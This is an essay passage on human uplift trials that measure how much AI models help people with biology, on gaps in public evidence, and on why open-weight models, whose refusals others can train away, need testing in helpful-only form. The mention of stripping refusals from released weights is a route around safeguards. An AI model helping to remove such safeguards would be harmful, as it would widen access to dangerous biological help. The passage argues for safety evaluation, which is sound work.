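Developers of open-weight models can't enforce classifiers or account checks after release. Whether this matters depends on how capable the models are in biology, and there is little public evidence on that. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. The other six were Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, and the last three had all released open-weight models. The list seems to leave out older work, since OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students by early 2024.

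No published human trial has shown an open-weight model matching a guarded one. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, but they have improved since the summer of 2025. A current open-weight model may well be as useful to a novice as the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. If so, substantial help with computer tasks is already available without enforceable safeguards. The laboratory trial's results make that less alarming than it sounds, but they become less reassuring as models make fewer mistakes.

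Official evaluators have said more about the leading models in general than about this comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models with tools such as web search were increasingly able to do parts of sensitive laboratory planning. Some official findings stay secret. In its report on Opus 4, Anthropic said that a US nuclear agency tested its models for nuclear and radiological risks but gave the company only high-level results, which Anthropic does not publish. Evaluators have good reason to keep dangerous details secret, but they could still publish an uplift ratio, its uncertainty and the number of participants.

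The case for such testing is strongest for open-weight models, because other people can train away the refusals. A helpful-only trial of an open-weight model therefore measures something close to the product itself. The same trial of a guarded chatbot measures what would happen if the safeguards failed, and the company can still improve those after release. Developers should test a version of an open-weight model without refusals before publishing the weights, with biologists as well as novices taking part.
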